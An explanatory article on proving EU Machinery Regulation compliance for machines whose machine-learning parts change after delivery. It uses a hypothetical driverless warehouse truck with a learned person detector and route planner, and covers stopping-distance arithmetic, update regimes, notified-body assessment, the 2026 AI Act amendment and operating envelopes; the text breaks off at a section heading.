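# Showing that a machine which keeps learning stays safe: the evidence a conformity assessor needs

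## Machines that keep learning after delivery

Some industrial machines contain a machine-learning model that changes after delivery. Such a model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The manufacturer may send a new version of the model, or the machine may adjust the model while it works.

In Europe, a machine that keeps learning after delivery must meet mandatory health and safety rules, as a press or a saw must, and its manufacturer has to show that it does. From 20 January 2027 those rules come from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive of 2006. Steijn, Janssens and colleagues (2018) pointed out to the Dutch labour ministry, in *Essential H&S Requirements for Industrial Machines Equipped with Machine Learning*, that practical machines with machine learning did not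 yet exist when the EU drew up that directive. An assessor who examines a saw can expect it to work in much the same way for the next ten years, but an assessor of a machine that keeps learning also needs to know about software that does not exist yet.

### A truck with two learned parts

One example is a driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse where people also work. It has two learned parts. A person detector uses images from the truck's cameras to trigger the brakes when someone is in the way. A route planner picks the path and speed, and it improves with experience. For example, after a few weeks it avoids the aisles that get congested before lunch.

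The truck is invented, but it closely resembles an example in *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The report compares a vehicle on predetermined routes, mostly separate from people, with one whose AI chooses its route and speed. The AI vehicle may travel faster, accelerate harder, turn suddenly or enter places with too little clearance, and people appear at random points along its route. Its brake wear is also harder to predict. Guards suit the vehicle on fixed routes, but for the AI vehicle ISO relies on sensors that detect bystanders and then slow, stop or reroute it, and on a speed limit low enough that contact does no harm.

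The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The person detector is part of a safety function because its purpose is to stop the truck before it hits somebody. The planner is not part of it, since its purpose is to move pallets quickly.

That does not make the planner harmless. A truck moving at speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes bite and a deceleration $a$, needs a stopping distance of

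$$s = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In a made-up but plausible example, the truck travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 3 metres to stop. If the detector reliably picks out a standing person at 4 metres, the truck stops with a metre to spare. Suppose the planner then learns that a certain aisle is usually empty and starts taking it at 2.5 metres per second. The stopping distance rises to about 4.4 metres, and the truck hits the person even though the detector works exactly as before.

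A conventional safeguard solves this. If a simple speed limiter that the planner cannot alter holds the truck to 2 metres per second, nothing the planner learns about aisles can lengthen the stopping distance. DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), from the testing arm of Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets the general rule that the safety-related parts of the control system take priority over process control, including any AI in it.

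ISO describes a clearer example of the same arrangement, a laser cutter that removes cut parts from a metal sheet with more than 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins. When a removal fails and a later attempt works, an automated central process analyses the data and can pass the result on to every other machine of the type, so the whole fleet keeps changing. But guards keep people away from the cutting table, and lifting a part differently doesn't create new ways to get injured. ISO sees no need for extra safety measures in this case.

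The detector is a much harder case because it is the safeguard. If it misses a person, nothing else in the truck as described so far would catch the error. ISO's report concludes that ordinary risk assessment can deal completely with AI that acts within predetermined limits, but it excludes AI in safety-related sensors, so its conclusion covers the planner but not the detector. In 2021 DGUV Test held that AI could not yet replace classical protective devices and that designers should prefer conventional technology wherever it can do the job, though it expected to revise that preference as technology advanced. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body concerned with occupational risks, lists vision systems that detect humans among the AI devices a machine may contain.

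Whether a part counts as a safety component can depend on what surrounds it as well as on its purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, so that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This test comes from the AI Act, not the Machinery Regulation, but it fits the truck well. A bad route from the planner wastes time when the speed limiter is in place, but could seriously injure someone without it.

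### Frozen models, batch updates and in-service learning

A model like the one in the detector is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training. A computer feeds example images through the formula, compares each output with the right answer ("person" or "no person"), adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers hope the finished model also works on images outside the training set.

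What happens to the parameters afterwards matters more for safety evidence than almost anything else about the model.

| Regime | What changes | When | Who can check it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing in the model: the parameters stay as they were at delivery | Never | The manufacturer and any outside assessor, before the truck goes to work |
| Batch update | The manufacturer trains a new version away from the truck, then installs it over the old one | On dates the manufacturer chooses | The manufacturer, and an outside assessor if one takes part, before anyone meets the new version |
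| In-service learning | The truck adjusts its own parameters or settings, using what it records at work | During use, perhaps every shift | Nobody, unless the designers build in an automatic check or hold each change back for review |

Most AI applications use frozen models, and Intertek (2025), a testing company, describes continuous learners as "only a small subset". One machine can also contain both kinds. The truck's manufacturer might send out a new detector four times a year and let each truck's planner adapt on its own. Forty trucks that left the factory with the same planner could then have forty different ones within a month.

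A major practical advantage of a frozen model is that its test results stay valid. As Steijn and colleagues observe, a traditional machine gives the same output for the same input unless something has broken, whereas a machine that can depart from its original programming may come to treat the same input differently. If a machine keeps learning in service, a successful test covers only the model as it was when tested. DGUV Test concludes that such a system needs continuous verification during operation, and says it is very difficult to ensure that the system functions correctly.

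Even so, DGUV Test gives two decent reasons to let a machine keep learning. The training data may have been limited, and field data can fill the gaps. Conditions may also drift from those the designers expected, and a model that keeps learning can adapt to them. DGUV Test leaves the choice to each application, where the benefits must be weighed against the risks. Its only firm requirement is that continuous learning must have no dangerous impact on the safety functions.

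### When the warehouse changes and the model does not

A machine with a frozen model can still become unsafe when its surroundings change. Suppose the manufacturer trained the detector mostly on people in light summer workwear. In December the staff put on dark padded coats and the firm dims half the lights. The distance at which the detector reliably picks out a person drops from 4 metres to 2.8, which is less than the 3 metres the truck needs to stop. The model's parameters have not changed, so checking the installed software against the approved version would not reveal the problem.

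One reason DGUV Test gives for monitoring machines in the field is that developers cannot fully specify the working environment in advance, and it can change over time. The data may also contain a hidden problem from the start. Steijn and colleagues imagine a welding robot that learns to treat welding as low-risk because everyone it has encountered nearby wore protective goggles. It would therefore underestimate the danger to someone walking past without goggles.

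Changes in the model and changes in the environment call for different evidence. A manufacturer can detect a changed model by comparing files and can then test the new version. To detect a changed environment, somebody has to look at the site or at data from it. Such a change does not alter the files, and repeating the old tests will not reveal it because the test images show the warehouse as it was before the change.

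A change in one model can also change the environment in which another operates. If the truck's planner learns a shortcut through an unlit loading bay, the frozen detector has to work in darkness that its developers may never have tested. An assessor who examined the planner and the detector separately could pass both and miss this problem.

### How a machine reaches the European market

The mandatory rules are called *essential health and safety requirements*. They mostly set goals and leave the manufacturer to decide how to meet them. For example, errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations.

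To find out which requirements apply, the manufacturer carries out a *risk assessment*. This involves defining the machine's limits (its intended use and foreseeable misuse), identifying the hazards, estimating how severe and how probable the harm would be, and deciding whether the risk needs reducing. The European Union also requires the manufacturer to reduce risk in a fixed order, first designing the hazard out if possible, then adding protective measures, and only then warning the user about what remains. For the truck, this means limiting its top speed first, then adding a clever detector, and finally putting a sign on the wall.

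*Conformity assessment* means demonstrating that a machine fulfils the requirements. The manufacturer does this alone for many machines, but for some it must bring in a *notified body*, an officially designated independent organisation. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six higher-risk categories that require third-party assessment. One consists of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another covers machines with such systems built in, but only those systems need the third-party assessment. The truck's detector could fall into these categories, but its planner could not, even though the planner decides which aisles the detector has to work in.

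The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so whether the detector qualifies is open to dispute. Intertek argues that a model trained before delivery can qualify if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on that training. On a narrower reading, a frozen detector would not qualify.

Once the assessment is complete, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the *CE marking* on the machine. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product conforms, though buyers sometimes mistake it for an authority's approval after testing. If a notified body took part, its number appears beside the marking.

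*Harmonised standards* make all this easier in settled fields. *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, explains that they supply the technical detail the law leaves out. A manufacturer that follows one gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation, although the requirements apply in full. Official guidance is also late. The drafts on AI safety functions for the European Commission's guide still lacked full approval from their own editorial group in autumn 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that the compliance-software firm keeps up to date. A notified body that receives the truck's detector today therefore has to rely heavily on its own judgement.

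### "No worse than before" and "still meets the requirement"

In EU type-examination, the notified body studies the technical documents and a specimen that represents the planned production. Its certificate can run for up to five years. A manufacturer that ships a new detector every quarter would release about twenty versions in that time, and people in the warehouse would spend most of those years near versions that were not in the specimen. The manufacturer must report modifications that may affect conformity and obtain additional approval for them. This suits batch updates, but a machine that learns in service produces no separate update to submit.

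The *reference version* is the version that the assessor examined. Manufacturers will want to argue that because the reference version passed and the new version is no worse, the new version passes too. This conflates two separate claims, that the new version is no worse and that it passes, and either can be true without the other.

Suppose an update shortens the detector's reliable distance from 4 metres to 3.5, because the manufacturer retrained it to cut down on false stops. The new version is plainly worse at detecting people than the reference version. The truck still needs only 3 metres, so if the requirement amounts to stopping before contact, it still meets the requirement. (There is a wrinkle here. The law also tells manufacturers to minimise risks they cannot eliminate, so giving away half a metre would probably need a good reason. Sudden stops that throw pallets off the forks might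 be one.)

Suppose the update lengthens the distance to 4.2 metres, and in the same month the warehouse owner seals the floor with a smoother coating. The truck can now brake at only 0.6 metres per second squared and needs about 4.3 metres to stop. The new detector performs better than the reference version, but the truck no longer meets the requirement and would also have failed with the old detector.

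A gap in the reference version has the same effect. If nobody tested that version on people kneeling at the bottom shelf, every later version can match it and still miss them. Under European Union law, even an unchanged product can fall out of conformity, and notified bodies must follow changes in the state of the art which indicate that an approved type may no longer comply.

Whether an update is "no worse" also depends on what the manufacturer measures and which version it compares the update with. An average detection distance of 4.2 metres could hide worse detection of people in dark clothing, since retraining can erode abilities that a model had before. And if each update only has to come within 10 centimetres of the previous version, eleven updates can all pass and still reduce the distance from 4 metres to 2.9. That is a reason to compare every update with the same fixed reference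 version.

Comparison remains attractive because it takes little effort. The manufacturer can run both versions on the same recordings and count the missed detections, without deciding how safe is safe enough. But to show that the new version meets the requirement, the manufacturer must also show that the reference version met it, that the recordings cover every way a worse detector could hurt someone, and that the warehouse, the floor and the people have not changed since the assessment.

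## What European machinery law requires to be shown

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out the requirements that the reference version has to meet. Most concern matters such as guards, brakes and noise, and apply to a learning machine as they do to any other. About a dozen clauses directly concern software that changes, and the assessor has to turn each one into something to check on a real truck.

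### Hazards that the manufacturer can foresee

The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that may arise later in the machine's life if, on the day of sale, they are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. For example, the truck's planner is designed to find quicker routes, and anyone with a site plan can foresee that one of them runs through the unlit loading bay. The manufacturer must therefore assess that hazard before the first truck leaves the factory. A bug that makes the planner prefer crowded aisles is not an intended evolution, so the clause on errors in control logic covers it instead of this one.

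An assessor can ask for a list of everything that may change after delivery, including how far each change can go, what hazard it could cause and what stops it. Gaps in the list are easy to find. For example, if the sales brochure advertises a truck that "learns your busiest aisles", that change should be on the list.

Protective measures must aim to eliminate risk throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime, which by definition includes digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees. The one exception is that where an objective cannot be met with the current state of the art, the manufacturer need only come as close to it as possible. Makers of learned detectors will want to rely on this exception, because no learned detector is perfect. An assessor should first ask whether a lower speed or a conventional sensor would have met the objective.

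Where applicable, users must also be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment and procedures they need. For the truck, that might mean a dummy in a dark padded coat and a page of instructions. This is one of the few requirements that could reveal when changes in the warehouse have made a frozen detector unreliable.

### What the machine may not change by itself

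Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then modify settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase.

The clause does not ban learning, but the word "could" makes it strict. The manufacturer has to show that the truck cannot learn anything dangerous, not only that it has learned nothing dangerous so far. This is easy to show for the planner's effect on speed, because nothing the planner writes reaches the separate speed limiter. It is extremely hard to show for a detector that retrains itself on the job. Any of the detector's parameters might contribute to a missed person, so the manufacturer would have to show that every combination the training could reach is safe. Without a fixed safeguard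 behind the detector, this requirement comes close to banning such retraining in practice.

To check this, an assessor can ask which values the learning software can write and what range each may take, then try to set one outside its range and see whether the truck blocks the change. The clause does not cover batch updates, because they come from the manufacturer rather than from the machine or an operator.

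Control systems with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must meet extra requirements. They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. For a truck whose route planner keeps learning, an assessor can test this by putting the quickest route through a forbidden area, letting the planner learn for a week and watching where the truck goes. But the test does not check whether the defined space is safe. If the manufacturer included an unlit loading bay in that space, a truck that drives through it complies with this clause, even though the people in the bay are no safer.

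It must also be possible at all times to correct such a machine so as to maintain its inherent safety. The Regulation does not specify who makes the correction or how. A sensible minimum would be a way to switch off the learning and restore an earlier version. The assessor can ask for a demonstration during a shift, with the network down.

These extra duties apply to the planner even though the law does not require a notified body to examine it, because they cover the control system whether or not the learned part performs a safety function.

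The most useful clause for the detector, which does not mention learning, requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command". Once winter coats and dim lights cut the detector's range below the truck's stopping distance, the detector is no longer fully effective, and it fails the requirement if the truck drives on. The assessor can test this by dimming the lights and checking whether the truck stops.

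Driverless trucks also fall under a chapter on mobile machinery. They must work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. Where relevant, a remote supervisor must receive alerts about dangerous or unforeseen situations, and may only stop the truck, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor's controls therefore cannot also be used to correct the planner. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they understand, so the truck's signals must still make its plans clear when the planner drops a route people were used to.

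### Records of what was running

The European Union's rules on records differ in what they cover and how long they last.

| Record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of safety software uploaded after delivery, and data on interventions | All | Five years from the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | Those with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy | One year from collection |
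| Evidence of changes to the installed software or its configuration | All | No period given |
| Technical documentation and declaration of conformity | All | At least ten years from the machine's first sale or use |

The retention periods differ, so if a worker brings a claim fourteen months after an accident, the manufacturer can still show which detector was running but may no longer have the record of its decisions.

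The version log also records only uploads, so if a detector retrains itself on board, its model could change every night for five years while the log still has a single entry. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires evidence of software changes, which comes closer to covering this case. An assessor can copy the model file from a truck, compute its fingerprint (a short code that changes if any part of the file does) and look for that code in the records.

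Section 1.1.9 also requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The truck must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running. The critical data for a learned detector surely include its parameters. If the detector learns on site, they arguably also include the images it learns from, since images taken through a smeared lens could spoil the model without any change to the code.

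The version log and the decision data serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The clauses do not give an injured worker the right to see the log or the data. On a strict reading, a manufacturer that wants service statistics would have to collect the data for them separately.

### The technical file

The file behind the CE marking contains the risk assessment and the results of calculations and tests. Authorities can also request the source code or programming logic of the safety software if they need it to check compliance, but they will find out little about a learned detector this way. The law defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, and a detector's few million parameters do not fit that definition.

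A more useful item in Annex IV applies when sensor data control an autonomous machine's safety operations. The manufacturer must then describe, where appropriate, the system's general capabilities and limitations, as well as the data and the development, testing and validation processes used. An assessor can compare this description with the test records. For example, if everyone in the test images wore summer workwear, the description should say that the system has not been tested on people in winter coats.

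For machines made in series, the file must also set out the internal measures that will keep them in conformity, and one would expect the update procedure to be among them. In a type-examination, the notified body need not take these measures into account, presumably because type-examination concerns the design and leaves production to the manufacturer. That division makes sense for a press, but if a detector has four new versions a year, the body can certify it without reading how the manufacturer will produce the next one.

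Full quality assurance, another procedure open to the manufacturer, fits batch updates better. The notified body approves the manufacturer's whole system for design, production and testing, including which tests it runs and how often. It then audits the manufacturer regularly and may visit unannounced. The manufacturer has to report changes to the quality system, so it could release a routine detector update under a procedure the body has already approved. The drawback is that the running version might never be tested by anyone outside the company.

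### Planned changes and substantial modifications

When a manufacturer reports a change to an approved type, the notified body carries out any tests the change requires and, if satisfied, issues an addition to the certificate. An assessor can compare the list of released versions with the certificate and its additions. Each version should have either an addition or a written reason why the change could not affect conformity.

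A different rule decides when a change to a truck already sold calls for a fresh conformity assessment. Article 3(16) defines a *substantial modification* as a physical or digital change, after the machine reaches the market or enters service, that meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
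- It makes necessary either guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Anyone who carries out such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and has to assess conformity again. (The law exempts private individuals who modify their own machines.)

The quarterly detector update fails the first condition because the manufacturer planned it, and the planner's new routes fail it for the same reason. Neither counts as a substantial modification, however much the truck's behaviour has changed, so the first assessment has to cover the later versions. If a notified body certified the detector, the type-examination rules still apply to its updates, but the planner may never be assessed again.

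Suppose instead that the warehouse owner, tired of false stops, pays a contractor to install another firm's detector. The manufacturer did not plan this change, and it increases the risk. The contractor has made a substantial modification if making the truck safe again requires a contact bumper wired into the safety controls, but not if it requires only a lower speed setting, even though the new detector is just as bad in both cases.

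When a planner learns something nobody foresaw, the change is digital and unplanned, but the duties fall on the "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification, and a planner is not a person in either sense. The original manufacturer stays responsible. It must correct, withdraw or recall the truck once it has reason to believe that the truck does not conform.

Article 3(16) does not set a minimum level of detail for a "planned" change or require the plan to be in the technical file, so a manufacturer could write "the software may be improved from time to time" and claim to have planned everything. The risk assessment is the best protection against this. If the manufacturer foresaw a change well enough to call it planned, it could also foresee the hazards, and an assessor can refuse to accept the change as planned unless the risk assessment covers them.

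### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

Assessment by an independent notified body is compulsory for every product in Annex I, Part A. Whether the detector needs one depends mainly on two entries there for self-evolving systems that use machine learning: item 5 for safety components sold separately and item 6 for systems built into machinery. For products in Part B, such as circular saws, the manufacturer can do without a notified body by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

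Frozen models qualify on the broad reading. The working definition in the Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* covers machine-learning software that relies on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. This definition matters in practice because the institute's certification arm is a notified body. Intertek takes the same view and counts reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) even when the developer has frozen the trained model.

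The argument for the broad reading is that freezing a model does not make it easier to understand. A frozen detector can still miss a kneeling person for reasons that nobody can find by inspecting its parameters. The criteria for Part A also support this reading. A category with serious inherent risk belongs there if, for example, it lacks harmonised standards or the methods for assessing its risk are uncertain, and both are true of frozen models today. Intertek and the Danish institute sell services to makers of such systems, so they stand to benefit from a wide definition, though that does not make it wrong.

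The narrow reading covers only models that change after delivery, and it rests more on the wording of the law than on prominent advocates. *Control systems in the new regulation*, an article in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) also divides the Regulation's idea of AI into these two parts. This distinction does not settle the dispute, but it gives the narrow reading its best argument. If every trained model is self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" add nothing to "machine learning", and lawyers usually assume that legislators include words for a reason.

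Other clauses also suggest that the law is concerned with machines that change after the sale. The risk assessment has to cover an "intended evolution" during the machine's life, and section 1.2.1 mentions a learning phase. A detector whose parameters never change after the sale does not evolve in any ordinary sense. IBF Solutions likewise describes the new problem as products whose self-learning software may change or expand their functions after they reach the market.

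The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the broad one fits the purpose better. Under either reading, the manufacturer of a detector sold as a separate component needs a notified body, because Part B already lists protective devices that detect people and there is no harmonised standard on AI under the Regulation. The choice of reading matters much more when the truck's manufacturer builds the detector in. A built-in detector is not a separately marketed safety component, and driverless trucks as such do not appear in either part of Annex I. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer could therefore assess a frozen built-in detector without a notified body.

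A cautious manufacturer will go to a notified body anyway. Doing so needlessly loses time and money, but if the manufacturer doesn't go and a court later adopts the broad reading, it will have sold every truck without a compulsory assessment.

### What the notified bodies have agreed

*Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, 2026) includes two recommendations on items 5 and 6. The Commission's expert group on machinery endorsed both in November 2025.

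Recommendation 00.513 confirms that under item 6 the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the whole machine. This follows from the Regulation's wording, and the 2026 amendment does not affect it. For the truck, the body examines the detector, while the manufacturer is solely responsible for the brakes, the floor and the planner. The range the detector needs depends on the truck's speed, so a careful body would make a maximum speed a condition of the certificate, as the Regulation allows.

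Recommendation 00.514 is out of date. It allows machinery notified bodies to check high-risk AI against the AI Act's requirements without full designation under that Act, provided they meet some of its rules for notified bodies. The wording comes from Article 43(3) of the AI Act, which no longer applies to machinery. The entitlement and its conditions have therefore lost their legal basis, and notified bodies have to follow the Machinery Regulation's own rules instead.

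### The 2026 amendment

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. For products covered by the laws in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU writes corresponding requirements into the product laws. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

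The Commission must now use delegated acts to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission adopts these acts itself, and they enter into force unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months. The requirements must reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes the rules on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 of that Act, which cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

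That list omits Article 43(4) of the AI Act, the provision written for systems that keep learning. Under Article 43(4), changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the first conformity assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission could not simply copy this rule across, because its power covers only Annex III and the definition of substantial modification is in Article 3.

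Manufacturers may have to describe their planned updates without getting the exemption in Article 43(4) of the AI Act. The Act's article on technical documentation is in Section 2, and the annex it relies on calls for a detailed description of pre-determined changes. Manufacturers have little need for the exemption, though, because Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation already exempts planned changes and does not require the manufacturer to document them at the first assessment.

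The dispute over frozen models also affects which AI the new requirements will cover. They will apply only to AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and a safety component's classification depends partly on whether the product needs third-party assessment. If a built-in frozen detector does not need assessment by a notified body, the new requirements may not apply to it either.

Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those made for the AI Act and gain a presumption of conformity for high-risk AI. IBF Solutions reports that the first one, EN 18286 on quality management, received its official reference on 14 October 2026. Compliance with a quality management standard can show that a company tests its detectors in an orderly way, but not that a particular detector detects a person at 4 metres.

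### Is there a legal gap until 2028?

The European Trade Union Confederation argues in Social Europe that the amendment leaves workers in a "two-year limbo", because the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, with no warning and no record that would let anyone find the cause.

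Much of this example would breach the Regulation once it applies in January 2027. The Regulation does not allow errors in control logic to lead to hazardous situations. If the braking system counts as self-evolving and the forklift operates with varying autonomy, the control system must also record its decisions. The claim that no equivalent duties exist is therefore too broad, although it is correct for several subjects.

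| Subject in the AI Act | What machinery law already requires | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A general description, where appropriate | Any standard that the data must meet |
| Logs | One year of decision data for self-evolving systems with varying autonomy | Decision data for other AI systems |
| Human oversight | A remote supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines, where relevant | A general duty for AI in other machines |
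| Quality management | An approved system, if the manufacturer chooses full quality assurance | A duty for every maker of high-risk AI |
| Monitoring after sale | Sample tests where appropriate, and a complaints register if necessary | A plan for tracking how the AI performs |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against corruption and foreseeable attacks | Little |

The lack of rules on training data is probably the most serious gap. TÜV AI.Lab (2026), an AI testing venture of the German inspection companies, lists adaptivity, changing behaviour in operation, and heavy dependence on the quality of training, validation and test data as characteristics of AI. Machinery law has clauses for changing behaviour but almost nothing on data quality, such as whether the detector's training images included enough people in dark coats.

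The complaint about timing is weaker. Under the same amendment, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products do not start until 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed in Section A. There will be a gap specific to machinery only if the Commission misses its deadline or weakens the requirements. The union confederation fears both, and EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

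Industry argued for the amendment on the grounds that one device should not have to satisfy two laws. Without it, a camera system that detects people would have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, risking separate assessments and conflicting interpretations. The two laws also define "substantial modification" differently, so a detector update could have counted as one under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

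The unions reply, with some justification, that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. Manufacturers could build its risk and quality management into their existing systems, and recommendation 00.514 let one notified body check against both sets of requirements. This weakens the argument about double assessments but not the one about conflicting definitions, which a single law handles better.

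### Guidance and standards at the end of 2026

The Commission's guide to the Regulation still lacks its part on AI safety functions, but the expert group endorsed four other chapters on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions. One covers section 1.1.9 and the points of section 1.2.1 on outside influences and version logs, but not the ban on hazardous changes that a machine makes to itself. The chapter on autonomous mobile machines is also unfinished.

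Even the finished guide will not permanently settle the dispute over self-evolving behaviour. The Commission confirmed that the guide is not binding, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text.

The Commission is also reviewing about 670 existing machinery standards for use under the new Regulation and will add restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. An assessor who finds one of these standards in the technical file should therefore check its official listing for restrictions. IBF Solutions reports that EN 50742, a new standard on protection against corruption, had reached its final draft. It should help an assessor identify the software and find evidence of tampering,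 but not judge whether a learned detector works.

The documents that deal with AI directly carry less legal weight:

- **ISO/TR 22100-5** is the 2021 report on machine learning in machinery, which leaves out AI in safety-related sensors. As a technical report it gives no presumption of conformity.
- **The revision of ISO 12100**, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery, takes up that report's content. IBF Solutions notes that the draft covers unintended self-developing behaviour, which would usefully complement the Regulation's clause on intended evolution. But in April 2026 France objected that the draft allows alternatives to physical guards where the Regulation requires them, and the expert group agreed that the text needed work.
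- **ISO/IEC TR 5469**, published in 2024, describes risk factors and methods for using AI within a safety function. It fits the detector better than anything else on this list, but it is also only a technical report.
- **ISO/IEC TS 22440** is the planned successor to TR 5469 and was still in development in 2025. It should turn that guidance into requirements that an assessor could test against, though publication alone would not make it a harmonised standard.

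## Written operating limits and the safety argument

Before testing the truck, its manufacturer has to write down what the truck is for and under what conditions its safety functions work. An assessor can treat that document as limited evidence. It sets in advance what the detector has to do, so the manufacturer cannot explain away a later failure as a case it never meant to cover, but it does not show that the detector works.

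The *operating envelope* is the documented set of tasks, places, conditions, people and speeds for which the manufacturer claims the machine is safe. Engineers who work on driverless cars call it the operational design domain, and most methods for writing one come from their field.

### Building the envelope

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for farm machines that carries over well to warehouses. Engineers start with a simple use case, such as tilling a stubble field, and refine it until it covers the weather and the region. They then derive the envelope from the function's requirements, the machine's capabilities and the results of the hazard analysis.

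The truck's use case might be carrying pallets of up to 1,000 kilograms between the racks and the loading bay while people pick goods in the same aisles. The use case should also cover foreseeable misuse. The night shift will switch off half the lights to save money, somebody will overload the forks, and pickers will kneel in the aisle to reach the bottom shelf even if the site rules forbid it.

Each of these then has to be made measurable so that a tester can set it up. For example, "poor lighting" could become "50 lux at floor level" (an office usually has around 500).

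The next step is to set permitted ranges, and their combinations matter as much as the ranges themselves. Suppose the truck has a detection range of 4 metres, or 2.8 in dim light, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, or 0.6 on a polished floor. At 1.5 metres per second, it can stop with at least 90 centimetres to spare if only one of these conditions is present. With both at once, it needs 2.6 metres to stop, which leaves less than 20 centimetres. A list of separate ranges would allow this because each value is acceptable by itself. The envelope therefore needs a rule for the combination, such as a speed limit of 1.2 metres per second, which gives a margin of one metre.

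| Variable | Permitted range | How the truck senses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | At least 200 lux at full speed, at least 50 at reduced speed | Light sensor |
| Floor | Braking of at least 1 m/s² at full speed, at least 0.6 at reduced speed | Test stop at the start of each shift |
| Load | Up to 1,000 kg | Weight sensor in the forks |
| Speed | 2 m/s; 1.5 in dim light or on a polished floor; 1.2 with both | Wheel sensors connected to the separate speed limiter |
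| Clothing | Any workwear, including dark padded coats | Only through the cameras |
| Posture | Standing, walking, bending or kneeling | Only through the cameras |
| Crowding | Up to four people within 10 metres | Only through the detector's own count |

The last column shows a problem with the bottom three rows. The truck can register that five people are nearby only if the detector finds all five, and a detector that misses a kneeling picker will not report that someone is kneeling. The manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the truck to enforce these limits. The manufacturer can either demonstrate that the detector works for the worst permitted clothing and posture and set the speed for that case, or rely on something outside the truck, such as a gate that counts people into the aisle.

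The envelope also needs a default for anything it doesn't list. Felske and colleagues adopt two modes from a road-vehicle standard. In restrictive mode, anything not listed is outside the envelope, and in permissive mode it is inside. Restrictive mode is the only sensible choice for a safety function near people, because under permissive mode the manufacturer would be claiming that anything it overlooked is safe.

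Their main addition to the road-vehicle methods is a description of the work, because a plough or a harvester changes the field it drives through. The truck also changes its surroundings, since every pallet it sets down can hide a person from its cameras, so the table should probably have a row for the height of the stacks at the aisle corners. The engineers then check the envelope against scenarios, revise whichever is incomplete, and repeat until the envelope stops changing.

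Narrow operating limits can still impose demanding safety requirements. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) describes vehicles that drive themselves around a freight depot, among human-driven vehicles and workers on foot, at no more than 15 miles per hour. That is slow for a road, but a truck at that speed would need about 26 metres to stop, given its brakes and reaction time.

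### Envelopes derived from data

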